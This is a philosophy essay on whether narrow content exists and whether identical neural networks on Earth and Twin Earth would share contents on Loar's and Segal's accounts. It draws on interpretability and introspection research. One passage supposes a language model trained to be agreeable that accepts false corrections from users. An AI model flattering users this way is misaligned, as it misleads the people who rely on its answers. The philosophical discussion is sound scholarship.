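Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, think that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne use the wrong test for narrow content. Internalists claim that thinkers represent something narrow, and an assignment can satisfy truth-conditionality without capturing anything that anyone represents. Truth-conditionality restricts a content's truth values only at indices where there is a thought with that content. An acceptable assignment would therefore still satisfy truth-conditionality if we changed its contents' truth values at worlds without thinkers.

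They also deny that a narrow content must pass the test. The test presupposes that each thought has a single truth value at its index, but a thought's narrow content might be false when its wide content is true. Loar should say this about Paul. They instead propose a representation constraint, which requires the assignment to give each thought a content that the thought really represents. This excludes the assignment that gives every thought the same content, since someone who believes that water is wet does not represent the same thing as someone who believes that Paris is in France.

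The proposal answers the charge that narrow content is trivial, but it doesn't help decide whether narrow content exists, since Burge would say that the contents people really represent are wide. It also doesn't help Segal avoid the argument about truth values. He holds that the content of a general thought is the one that makes it true or false, so his account has to pass the original test as well.

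### Did internalists mean another kind of narrowness?

Bourget and Mendelovici also think that content can depend on particular things inside a thinker and still be internal. Mirror Man has two experiences, one on each side. Perhaps K means that the person causing *this* experience is human, and W means the same with "this" referring to the other experience. The two thoughts then differ in content, and the index isn't needed to explain why one is true and the other false. Searle had proposed contents of this sort, and Chalmers used the idea in his response to the book. Chalmers also pointed out that some of the book's arguments would work against any view on which qualitative facts determine content, even if these included facts about the surroundings. In a perfectly symmetrical universe, two people could think "I am hungry" about themselves, and no qualitative fact, inside or outside them,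 would distinguish the two.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne had anticipated this retreat and called the result "quasi-narrow" content. They object that the claim that some content is quasi-narrow may be trivial. If the events in a thinker's brain could not have occurred in any other possible world, no two possible thoughts would depend on the same internal things, and any assignment would count as quasi-narrow. Bourget and Mendelovici reply by defining an object as Tom Hanks's nose exactly as it actually is, including its distance from Halley's Comet. Having this object on his face is not an intrinsic property of Hanks, because it requires the whole universe to be a certain way. They conclude that things that exist in only one world don't belong among a thinker's internal features, so the claim isn't trivial.

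In *Reply to Bourget and Mendelovici* (2022), Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne consider how to define "internal" so that it excludes such objects. One possibility is to count some parts of a person as internal if their existing together requires nothing of the surroundings beyond what the person's existence requires. They note that logic doesn't guarantee a single largest class of such parts for each person, so the definition may not settle what a person's internal state includes.

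Even if somebody finds a good definition, Loar and Segal can't use this kind of narrowness for the purpose they share. Oscar's and Twin Oscar's experiences are exactly alike, but they are two separate experiences. So if Oscar's thought is about the cause of *this* experience, meaning his own, Twin Oscar's thought has a different content. Segal also had another reason to refuse, because he held against Searle that someone thinking about a snake need not be thinking about an experience. Bourget and Mendelovici can say that the twins' contents are of the same type, with a place in each for the thinker's own experience. But then the twins share only a pattern with a gap, much like Segal's formula with a variable, and it becomes something true or false only when a twin's own experience fills the gap.

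## Would identical networks in different worlds share contents on Loar's account?

Loar wrote about people and imaginary brains rather than computers, so any verdict about artificial networks has to be inferred from his texts. Chalmers suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers could interpret AI systems in terms of narrow content, but he means his own version of narrow content, not Loar's.

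An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a series of calculations. Its weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the others. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights until it does some task well, which for a language model is mainly predicting text. Two networks with the same design and weights perform the same calculations on the same input, so they seem to be ideal twins.

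### Copied networks and separately trained twins

Such a pair could arise in two ways. In the copied-network case, engineers on Earth train a language model on Earth's books and letters and send a copy to Twin Earth. The copy answers questions there while the original answers questions on Earth. In the twin-training case, engineers on each planet separately train a network on their own planet's texts, which happen to be the same word for word. They start from the same initial weights and present the texts in the same order, so the two networks end up with identical weights.

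For the two networks to be trained on identical texts, the texts must date from before anyone had analysed water, because later chemistry books on the two planets would describe different molecules. Texts written up to 1750 might be too few to train a good model, but Twin Earth stories always idealise something. Networks suit the story better than people in one respect, because a computer, unlike Oscar's body, need not contain any water.

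Both copies learned "water" from people who used it for H2O, but the separately trained networks learned it from different communities, one of which used it for XYZ.

### Weights and thoughts

A network's weights normally stay the same while it answers a question, so they are more like what a person knows while asleep than like a thought she is having. The patterns of activity that an input produces in the network are better candidates for thoughts.

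Weights could still matter to belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalist theories, on which to believe something is to have suitable dispositions, such as dispositions to behave in certain ways or to enter other mental states. Some versions also require dispositions to have conscious experiences. The paper calls the versions without this requirement "narrow", a use of the word unrelated to narrow content. If experience isn't required, a network's weights might give it standing beliefs even when it is idle.

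Identical weights therefore give two networks the same dispositions, but the networks have the same thoughts only if they also receive the same input. If one user asks about soup and another about gardening, the networks will be in different states. Many language models also generate their words partly at random, so the random outcomes have to match as well.

It is less obvious whether two such networks count as exact duplicates. A footnote in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) raises the question of whether copies of one network are internal duplicates if they run on computers with different computational power. For Loar the difference in power shouldn't matter much, because a faster chip doesn't change which states lead to which others. If psychological content depends on conceptual role, the copies could share it even if they aren't exact physical duplicates.

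The same footnote raises the question of whether a database that an AI system regularly consults is internal to it. Suppose the database on Twin Earth contains measurements of XYZ. Then the two systems aren't duplicates if the database is part of the system, and they get different inputs if it is part of the surroundings. Either way, comparing them would no longer test whether duplicates share contents, so it is simplest to suppose that neither network consults anything.

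### Psychological content in the two cases

On Loar's 1988 account, a belief's psychological content depends on its conceptual role and on how the thinker conceives things. Conceptual role raises a difficulty for language models. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colin McGinn described conceptual roles in terms of the probabilities a thinker would assign to some attitudes given others. A language model also calculates conditional probabilities, but of words given earlier words. It may give "cheese" a high probability after "the moon is made of" because people often write that, which doesn't mean it believes the moon is made of cheese.

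A more promising candidate would be a state that plays the same role in many different conversations. Suppose a network enters one state when it reads that the garden is dry and another when it reads that rain is coming. If the two states together lead it to advise waiting, however the user words the question, they have something like conceptual roles. *AI Wellbeing* argues that language agents, which add components such as memory and planning to a language model, can have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories of belief and desire it considers. A follower of Loar could accept this as a reason to think that some networks have states with conceptual roles, but would still need a reason to think that the network conceives of anything.

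If both conditions hold, the networks share psychological content in both cases. The problem of what to hold fixed across contexts doesn't arise for exact duplicates, because everything inside them is the same. The separately trained networks have different histories, but those histories only caused the weights to be as they are. If each network thinks that the garden needs water, the thought's realization conditions include situations where the garden needs H2O and situations where it needs XYZ.

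The agreement could end if engineers trained the copies further. Suppose the network on Earth learned a lot about ice and the one on Twin Earth did not. Loar would then have to say whether their conceptions of water were still the same. Stalnaker's complaint that Loar provides no way to decide this would apply to networks as well as to people.

### Whose word is "water"?

If the separately trained networks have beliefs with social content, however, that content differs between them, because one learned its word from people who drank H2O and the other from people who drank XYZ. Nobody could discover this difference in their histories by inspecting the networks. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains the externalist view that a complete account of a language user's computational architecture might leave us far from knowing the content of what the user says, because we would at least need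 to know how other people use the same words. Loar could agree with this about social content.

The copied networks should at first share their social content too, since both learned from Earth's speakers. If the copy on Twin Earth outputs "The local lake contains water", the sentence is false by Earth's usage. Readers there will probably think it is true, because they will take "water" to be their own word.

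Davies imagines making this journey himself and concludes that the narrow content of his beliefs about water would stay the same. He thinks that others might then ascribe beliefs about the Twin Earth liquid to him. This is doubtful for a new arrival, since on the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of the beaker, a concept can keep its old anchor at least for a while. But over the years, a traveller who talked to the locals might come to use "water" as they do.

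A network whose weights never change can't adapt gradually like this, but every conversation gives it words from a local speaker. If someone writes, "The water from my well tastes odd," the network may reason about whatever that person calls "water". Its social content would then arguably be local from the first reply. The two copies would defer to speakers in the same way, since they have the same dispositions, but those speakers would be on different planets.

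It is hard to tell whether a network defers in Loar's sense. A model might withdraw a claim about arthritis in the thigh as soon as a user corrected it, as Burge's patient did. But if its training had made it agreeable, it might accept a false correction just as readily. Deference requires treating other people as authorities on what a word applies to, and a model that agrees with everyone isn't doing that.

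Chalmers says language models arguably inherit the meanings of the natural language they use. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, he considers how to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief, and notes that externalism makes this difficult. One option is to look only for narrow content, which he thinks may be enough for many purposes. Another is to let the interpreter use facts about the environment where available and rely on relatively narrow contents otherwise.

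Under the first option, researchers on both planets could give the separately trained networks the same interpretation. Loar's view of belief reports suggests that they would have trouble writing that interpretation down. Each team might record that its network believes water is good for plants, but the two teams would mean different things by "water". So even if they agreed that the networks shared a content, they could still lack a neutral sentence to express it.

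### A printout from an unknown planet

Suppose somebody finds a printout from one of the networks without knowing which planet it came from. It reads, "The well is low, so leave the garden dry today and keep the water for drinking." As with Loar's diary, we can follow the reasoning without knowing what liquid is in the well. If the network had thoughts that led it to give this advice, those thoughts would explain it equally well on either planet.

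But the diary's reader knew that a person had written it. She could have imagined herself in a writer's place just as easily if no thinker had produced the page. Suppose a printer connected to a thermometer and a light sensor prints "Hot and sunny today" whenever both readings are high. The reader would understand this sentence as easily as she understood the diary entry with the missing date, but the concepts of heat and sunshine are hers, not the printer's. The diary case therefore supports the claim that a thinker's psychological content doesn't depend on which planet the thinker is on, but it doesn't help us decide whether there is a thinker.

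The diary entry also recorded an action, the phone call to Maria, which the writer's thoughts were supposed to explain. As Chalmers points out, a pure language model acts mainly by producing utterances, so the printout is both our evidence that the network had thoughts and nearly everything those thoughts would have to explain. We would have more evidence if the network controlled water deliveries and ordered more when the well was low, although even a float valve can adjust a supply to a falling level. The evidence would be better if the network also drew conclusions that nobody had built into it, such as that the cook should plan a meal that needs no boiling.

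The words on the printout may be meaningful even if the network has no thoughts. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, asks whether language models meaningfully use the words they produce or only simulate language use by producing plausible text. He notes that some have tried to answer this by applying theories of mental content. Loar's distinction gives a reason to treat what the words mean and what the network thinks, if anything, as separate questions. If we learned that the printout came from Twin Earth, we would know what "water" means in the language spoken there, but not whether the network had conceived of a well, a garden or anything else.

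### A network that has only read

On Loar's 2003 account, conceptual roles aren't enough for content, even if the networks have them, because content starts from phenomenal intentionality and a concept such as *water* needs connections with perception. A text-only network may connect *water* with *river*, *rain* and *thirst*, but these connections never lead to a perceptual experience, because the network has never seen a river or felt thirsty. If the twin networks have no experience at all, they share conceptual roles, but neither has any internal content about water.

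The text-only network is almost the reverse of Loar's isolated brain, which has a rich inner life but refers to nothing outside it. The network's words may refer to water, thanks to the people who wrote its texts, but there is nothing it is like to be the network. An externalist could therefore credit the network with thoughts about water and deny them to the brain, whereas Loar would do the opposite. Loar describes this lack of inner life with a phrase from John McDowell, saying that if all content were externally determined, it would be "all darkness within".

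Logic may be an exception, because Loar counts logical concepts as narrow. If a network reasoned with a state that had the role of "and", that state could express conjunction without the network having any experience, and the same might be true of its arithmetic. The twin networks could then share the thought that seven is prime without sharing any thought about water. But this assumes that the networks reason. A logic gate in a pocket calculator also outputs a one only when it receives two ones, and nobody believes it is thinking that two things are both true.

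Someone might suggest that a network perceives by reading text. Loar doesn't require vision, since he thinks blind people's spatial concepts presumably get their content from touch, hearing and the sense of their own bodies. But these senses present objects laid out in space. If there were something it was like to receive a string of characters, it is hard to see why the experience would be directed at rivers rather than at the characters. The twins might then share a content, but it would be about writing.

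If Pitt is right that thinking has a feel of its own, a text-only network could think about water without perceiving anything, provided it had the right experience of thinking. It would not need cameras, but the question of whether it has experience would be no easier to answer.

Loar doesn't say which physical systems have experience. He asks how anything in the brain could account for directedness, notes that the same question arises for felt qualities in general, and sets it aside. So although he would say that a network without experience has no phenomenal intentionality, he gives no reason to think that a computer could never have experience.

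He also doesn't show that networks with the same weights must have the same experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy qualifies its definition of narrow content by saying that if some form of dualism is true, so that a thinker has intrinsic properties that its physical properties don't determine, an exact duplicate must share those properties too. Two physically identical networks could then differ in experience, and so in content, even if content is narrow. In that case, engineers couldn't conclude that two networks shared their contents just by comparing the hardware and the weights.

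### Adding cameras and microphones

Many current models accept images and sound as well as text. We can extend the twin-training case by supposing that lakes, fruit and everything else look the same in photographs from both planets. A network trained on these photographs could learn to tell lemons from limes and to connect the word "lemon" with how lemons look. This would give its *lemon* state some of the perceptual connections that a text-only network lacks.

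Loar says that a recognitional concept purports to refer in two ways, through the ability to imagine things of the relevant kind and through a disposition to respond to visual experiences of them. A network can respond to pictures of lemons, and if it also generates images, it can produce new pictures of them on request. But Loar describes both the ability and the disposition as involving experience. A sorting machine in a packing plant can respond to lemons too, and we don't usually suppose that lemons look like anything to it.

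Loar also uses Ned Block's "inverted earth" thought experiment, a colour version of Twin Earth. He takes it to show that the same colour experience could be of different properties in different circumstances. To adapt the idea to cameras, suppose that lemons on Twin Earth are blue but that people there call their colour "yellow". A filter in the Twin Earth camera makes a lemon there produce the same signal as a lemon on Earth. The two networks then receive the same pictures with the same captions. If seeing the pictures is an experience for the networks, and that experience depends only on what happens inside them, lemons look the same to both although their colours differ. If seeing the pictures isn't an experience for them, the networks share a signal and a way of processing it.

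Adding sound makes only a limited difference. Recordings of people talking about rivers would bring a network little closer to a river than text about one would. Recordings of running water would at least depend on the water itself. But Loar's account requires the network to hear the water, and, as with pictures, detecting a pattern in a recording may not amount to hearing.

### Can a network report its own states?

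A language model's descriptions of its experience are poor evidence that it has any, because it learned to write from people who constantly describe theirs. Some recent experiments avoid part of this problem by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its reports change too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, identified patterns of activity associated with particular concepts. He then added one of these patterns to a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best performers, detected and named the concept only about a fifth of the time, even with the most effective version of the method. It almost never reported an injected thought when Lindsey had added nothing.

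In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also added the pattern for that word to the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. The model's answer therefore seemed to depend partly on its earlier internal state and not just on the text.

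These results bear on the worry about the printout because they suggest that some of a model's reports depend on its internal states. They are much weaker evidence that the model has a point of view. A car with an oil sensor can reliably warn its driver that the oil is low without having any concept of oil. Lindsey's models were far less reliable, but greater reliability alone would not meet Loar's requirement. Loar wanted to know how things are for the thinker, and a model's naming an active pattern doesn't show that things are any way for the model.

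The experiments also couldn't settle whether the twins' contents are narrow. Suppose researchers on both planets repeat the first experiment with the separately trained networks. Each team finds the pattern that goes with the word "water", adds it to its network's activity, and reads the reply, "I notice a thought about water." Loar would expect the replies to match, because a psychological content that the networks shared would be equally available to both. But a follower of Burge would also expect them to match. On Burge's view, each network reports its thought with a word borrowed from its own community, so the replies can be identical even though one is about H2O and the other about XYZ.

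## Would identical networks share contents on Segal's account?

Segal ties content to psychological explanation and not to experience, so the twin networks might share contents on his account even if there is nothing it is like to be either of them. His arguments concern people, and we have to infer how they apply to networks:

1. The cognitive content of a general concept depends only on the thinker's intrinsic properties.
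2. Two networks with the same design and weights are in matching internal states when they process the same input in the same way.
3. So if such a state has cognitive content, it has the same content in both networks.
4. The content of a general thought determines how the world must be for the thought to be true.
5. So the networks' general thoughts have the same truth conditions.

In the twin-training case, where the texts date from before anyone had analysed water, each network's water concept would be true of both H2O and XYZ. The copied networks' concept might apply to less if their training texts included modern chemistry. If a model trained on modern books ties its concept to H2O, as Segal ties his own, the model and its copy on Twin Earth would still share a content, but that content would cover only H2O. The copy would therefore be wrong to call the local liquid water.

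The result doesn't extend to singular thoughts, because Segal claims only that non-singular concepts are narrow. If each network is thinking about its own user, the two thoughts are about different people.

### Do we need beliefs to explain what a network does?

The result holds only if the networks' states have cognitive content at all. A natural test is whether we need such content to explain what a network does.

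In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers grants that we could in principle predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm and its interaction with its surroundings. But he thinks such an explanation would be hard for people to follow, would not tell us why the system acted as it did, and would miss generalizations. A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough either. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

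In one of the experiments he describes, Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for where a language model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They disrupted the activity that the words "The Eiffel Tower" produced, so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Paris". Then they restored the original activity in one part at a time to see which parts brought the answer back. Researchers can adjust the part they find so that the model answers "Rome", and the altered model will also advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. A change of belief would explain both outputs. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the altered model doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower", which is odd if it believes the tower is there.

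The method also suggests that the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Chalmers takes this as a sign that the method isn't revealing a robust concept of cheese. A follower of Segal could compare the model to Alf, who had one concept for "arthritis" and another for "arthrite". The comparison is fair only if the model's state for each word affects a range of conclusions about cheese. If each state affects only which word comes next, there is no point in calling it a concept.

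The game Othello provides better evidence. Two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of her own turns them to her colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game, then trained separate programs, called probes, to identify the piece on each square from the network's activity. When they changed the activity for a black piece on square e4 to the activity for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white piece. So this activity keeps track of the game and guides what the network does.

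Sceptics doubt that language models have anything comparable. Chalmers cites Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that people should not describe the models of the time as having beliefs. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that models lack the attitudes needed to give their outputs meaning, because of how engineers train them and how they process information. Others point out that a model's answer may change with the wording of the question. Chalmers replies that people are unreliable too, and that models answer many questions consistently.

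Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by introducing "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This is useful for engineers, but for Segal's purposes it makes the condition too easy to meet. Cognitive content is supposed to explain reasoning, and a thermostat doesn't reason. The Othello network is a better candidate, because the effect of its state for e4 depends on what it represents about the rest of the board.

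### A network that learned about phlogiston

Suppose engineers train a text-only network on chemistry texts from the 1780s, when some chemists explained burning by phlogiston and others by oxygen. If asked why a candle goes out in a closed jar, the network can answer that the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold, or that the flame has used up the oxygen. If a concept of oxygen helps to explain the second answer, a concept of phlogiston helps to explain the first in the same way. Segal's argument about Stahl then seems to show that, since no real substance gave the *phlogiston* state its content, the *oxygen* state doesn't need a real substance to have content either.

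The date of the texts matters because modern books say that phlogiston doesn't exist. A network trained on them would use the two words quite differently, but Segal's argument compares concepts of kinds that the thinker believes in.

The concepts of oxygen and phlogiston are in one respect more alike for the network than for a person. A chemist who believed in both substances would have breathed oxygen all his life, but the network has encountered neither and learned both words from sentences. An externalist can still point out that some of the people who wrote those sentences had collected oxygen in jars, while none had collected phlogiston.

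So the parity of explanation carries over to the network, but it shows less than it did for Stahl. Nobody doubts that Stahl had thoughts that explained his experiments, but a sceptic doubts that the network has thoughts that explain what it writes. The parity would also hold if neither state had any content and both words were only parts of a pattern in the text. The network might also be predicting what a follower of one theory or the other would write, without believing either, though it could still need a concept of phlogiston to do this, as a historian of chemistry does.

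In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill are more optimistic. They note that people readily think about things that don't exist, and argue that concepts get their meaning from their relations to one another, which language models partly reproduce. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that such theories traditionally require complex patterns of inference, like those in a mental theory. A network that could argue both sides of the phlogiston debate in 1785 might meet that requirement. But Segal also needs the phlogiston theory to be false, so he needs the network's concepts to have truth conditions as well as relations to one another.

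### The same text about a different subject

The Othello network provides a test of whether identical networks share contents on Segal's account. On Earth, engineers train it on lists of moves, which name only the squares. In another world nobody plays Othello, but two families, the Turners and the Coles, share a valley of 64 fields. When one family claims an empty field and so traps a line of the other's fields between two of its own, it takes the trapped fields too. The land registry lists the claims, and by coincidence its records match the lists of Othello moves character for character. Engineers there train a network on these records from the same initial weights, and the two networks end up identical.

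Suppose each network has a state that leads it to rely on corners never changing sides, since nobody can trap a corner. Chalmers hopes that researchers will build "thought logging" systems, which would list an AI system's attitudes as they occur. The log might list a belief that corner pieces never change colour for the network on Earth, and a belief that corner fields never change hands for the one in the valley. Segal can't accept both entries as they stand. The networks are duplicates and the thought is general, so either the two states share a truth condition or neither has one.

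Nothing inside the networks makes their concepts about pieces rather than fields. Segal could say that the concepts are true of both, as he does with Oscar and the two liquids. The shared thought would then be about any 64 places that two sides take from each other under these rules. This reasonably describes what such a simple network has learned.

But it has an awkward consequence, like the one about hydrogen. Suppose the Othello players and the valley are in the same universe, and a court once made the Turners give the Coles a corner field, but the registry never recorded the transfer. Then corners do sometimes change sides, and the network trained on Othello is wrong that they never do. It is strange that a liquid on a distant planet could make Oscar wrong about water, and even stranger that a lawsuit could make a network wrong about a board game. Segal could reply that once a court intervenes,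 the valley no longer follows the rules and the concept isn't true of it, but that would make the thought that corners never change sides true by definition.

The problem is worse for a language model. Everything people have written in two worlds could match character for character but be about entirely different subjects. This would be an enormous coincidence, but it seems possible. Following David Lewis, Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the related point that any set of marks has infinitely many possible interpretations.

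Segal's treatment of Oscar relies on the two liquids looking and tasting the same, so it doesn't help with a text-only network. Such a network has only words such as "clear" and "wet", and in the other world those words mean something else too. For the same reason, we can't follow Chalmers's suggestion of replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

The two subjects need share only a pattern. If Segal says that the networks' thoughts are true when some things, somewhere, fit that pattern, his condition is far too easy to satisfy. Any consistent theory will fit some things if there are enough of them and we may group them however we like. The phlogiston theory would then be true, although not of anything that burning releases. Putnam raised a similar problem about human language, so it doesn't arise only for networks, but people have more than text to connect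 their words with the world.

### What inside a network could select its subject?

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that researchers should settle whether models' representations are grounded in the world by studying the representations, not by thought experiment alone. Such studies could help show whether a network has belief-like states. But researchers would find the same structures in both networks, so they couldn't tell from these studies which subject either network was about.

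Chalmers divides the principles in theories of mental content into two groups. Under information principles, a state represents what it carries information about, perhaps during evolution or training. These principles would presumably connect one network's states with Othello pieces and the other's with fields, so Segal can't use them to give the networks the same content. Under use principles, what a state represents depends on what the system does with it. Identical networks use their states in the same way, at least as far as their outputs, so content based on use could be narrow. However, Chalmers notes that use theories often leave content indeterminate, and here use doesn't even distinguish a board game from a land dispute.

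Perhaps the networks' contents are about the text itself. Chalmers asks whether language models' attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, and finds the question tricky. Our two language models predict the next characters equally accurately. But a model receives text as numbers that stand for pieces of words, and in a third world the same numbers might stand for musical notes. If so, the only subject all three networks could share is the sequence of inputs. They might all represent that one kind of input usually follows another, but that wouldn't be a thought about phlogiston.

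Adding a camera would narrow the choice. Fields don't look like Othello pieces, so networks trained on pictures of them would no longer be identical, and Segal wouldn't have to give them the same content. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. On their view, a model that takes images as input might represent only patterns of pixels. Reference depends instead on whether learning selected the model's internal states because they carry information that guides successful behaviour. The original networks could therefore represent different things, because the same states might have been useful for keeping track of pieces in one world and fields in the other. But this difference would lie in the networks' histories, which Segal can't use to distinguish their contents.

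A thinker's needs could also help determine what its words mean. Mandelkern and Linzen, who defend the view that language models' words can refer, imagine Izzy, a man who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. He communicates with other people only through text on a screen that responds to his brainwaves, and one day he writes, "Get me out of here!" Suppose he has a twin in a world where those words mean "Turn down the lights". If both men hate being confined and would calm down only if somebody let them out, then something inside them supports reading the words as a request to be let out, whatever their communities mean by them. A text-only network may have no needs of this kind.

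If nothing inside the two language models determines what their states are about, Segal should probably say that those states have no truth conditions about water, phlogiston or whatever the other world's writers had in mind. By his own standard, the models have no cognitive content about these things. This is consistent, but weakens the link between content and explanation. We seemed to explain the models' answers by attributing beliefs to them, as we did with the Othello network's moves. If the explanation works equally well whatever the beliefs are about, the usefulness of attributing a belief doesn't show that the state has a particular subject.

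### Do a language model's words refer?

Externalists can easily hold that the two language models' words are about different subjects. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that words refer through their "natural histories", the causal links between a community's use of a word and what it stands for. If ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, they say nothing about the mathematician Peano. But a student named Luke who texts the same sentence has said something false about him, even if he has never read anything else about Peano. Luke's use of the name goes back to Peano through other speakers, and a model's use might too. The contrast with Segal is blunter in *Making AI Intelligible*, which calls the search for reference in internal computation "wrong-headed through and through".

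Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have a decisive argument that models' words refer. They think whether the words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, and they distinguish this from the question of whether the model itself refers to anything. Segal could therefore accept that the words on the screen refer to water while denying that the network thinks about it. The Peano example is also compatible with his view, because he allows that concepts of individuals have a wide content as well as a narrow one. He does disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen about "water", because he holds that its extension changed when speakers learned the chemistry, and they say it is obviously wrong that its meaning changed.

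Other externalists have developed the idea. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Steffen Koch argued in 2025 that model-generated text can inherit reference from the training data, at least for names and certain other terms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes Patrick Butlin's proposal that a model defers to people simply by adjusting its use of words to theirs, so its concepts could come to match theirs as well. Segal would presumably reject this proposal, since he denies that Alf acquires the doctor's concept by deferring to him.

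Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history doesn't determine what it refers to. Every sample of H2O that people have called "water" also contained oxygen. The history can explain why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, but not why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve this, because what chemists mean by "water" varies with what they are doing. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept the normal mixture of isotopes, but she may need a more specific mixture for a sensitive experiment.

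Segal made a similar complaint about Putnam's samples, but Ostertag's objection doesn't help Segal with the two language models. History can at least distinguish one world's subject from the other's, as it distinguishes H2O from XYZ, but nothing inside the networks distinguishes them.

Ostertag also points out that Kripke requires someone who picks up a name to intend to use it as the previous speaker did. If this is right, externalists too need models to have something like mental states. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the kind of implicit intention young children have might be enough, and leave open whether models can have it.

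Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that literal meaning requires intentions and that models lack them. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention helped to determine which kind of bat she meant. They conclude that a model's outputs have no literal meaning, although readers can still learn from them. On this view, the two language models' sentences are not about anything in either world.

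Internalists might seem natural allies for Segal. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, cite his book in support of the view that people communicate because their individual languages overlap enough. They argue that causal-history accounts of reference suit names and natural-kind terms but not words such as "democracy" and "here". They also doubt that the pieces of words that models process, such as the "lessness" in "motionlessness", have the right sort of history. They hold that people, rather than words, refer.

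But Baggio and Murphy don't think that current models have internal meanings instead. They say that models lack the mental structures that connect people's language with the world. They propose that a model's text is about whatever it would be about if a human had written it. In our two worlds, humans would have written the same text about different things, so what it was about would depend on the local language, not on anything the networks shared. This fits the answer that neither network has truth conditions of its own.

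Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think it obvious that nothing would follow about reference, however fluent the model was. Suppose the trails matched an ordinary model's training texts exactly, so that the two networks were identical. Mandelkern and Linzen could say that only the ordinary model's words refer, because ants have no speech community. Segal has to treat the networks alike. He credits the people of Dry Earth with a concept of water, but they at least seem to see rivers and drink from taps. If it is absurd that ant trails could teach a network about phlogiston, a follower of Segal should conclude that text alone couldn't teach an ordinary network about it either.
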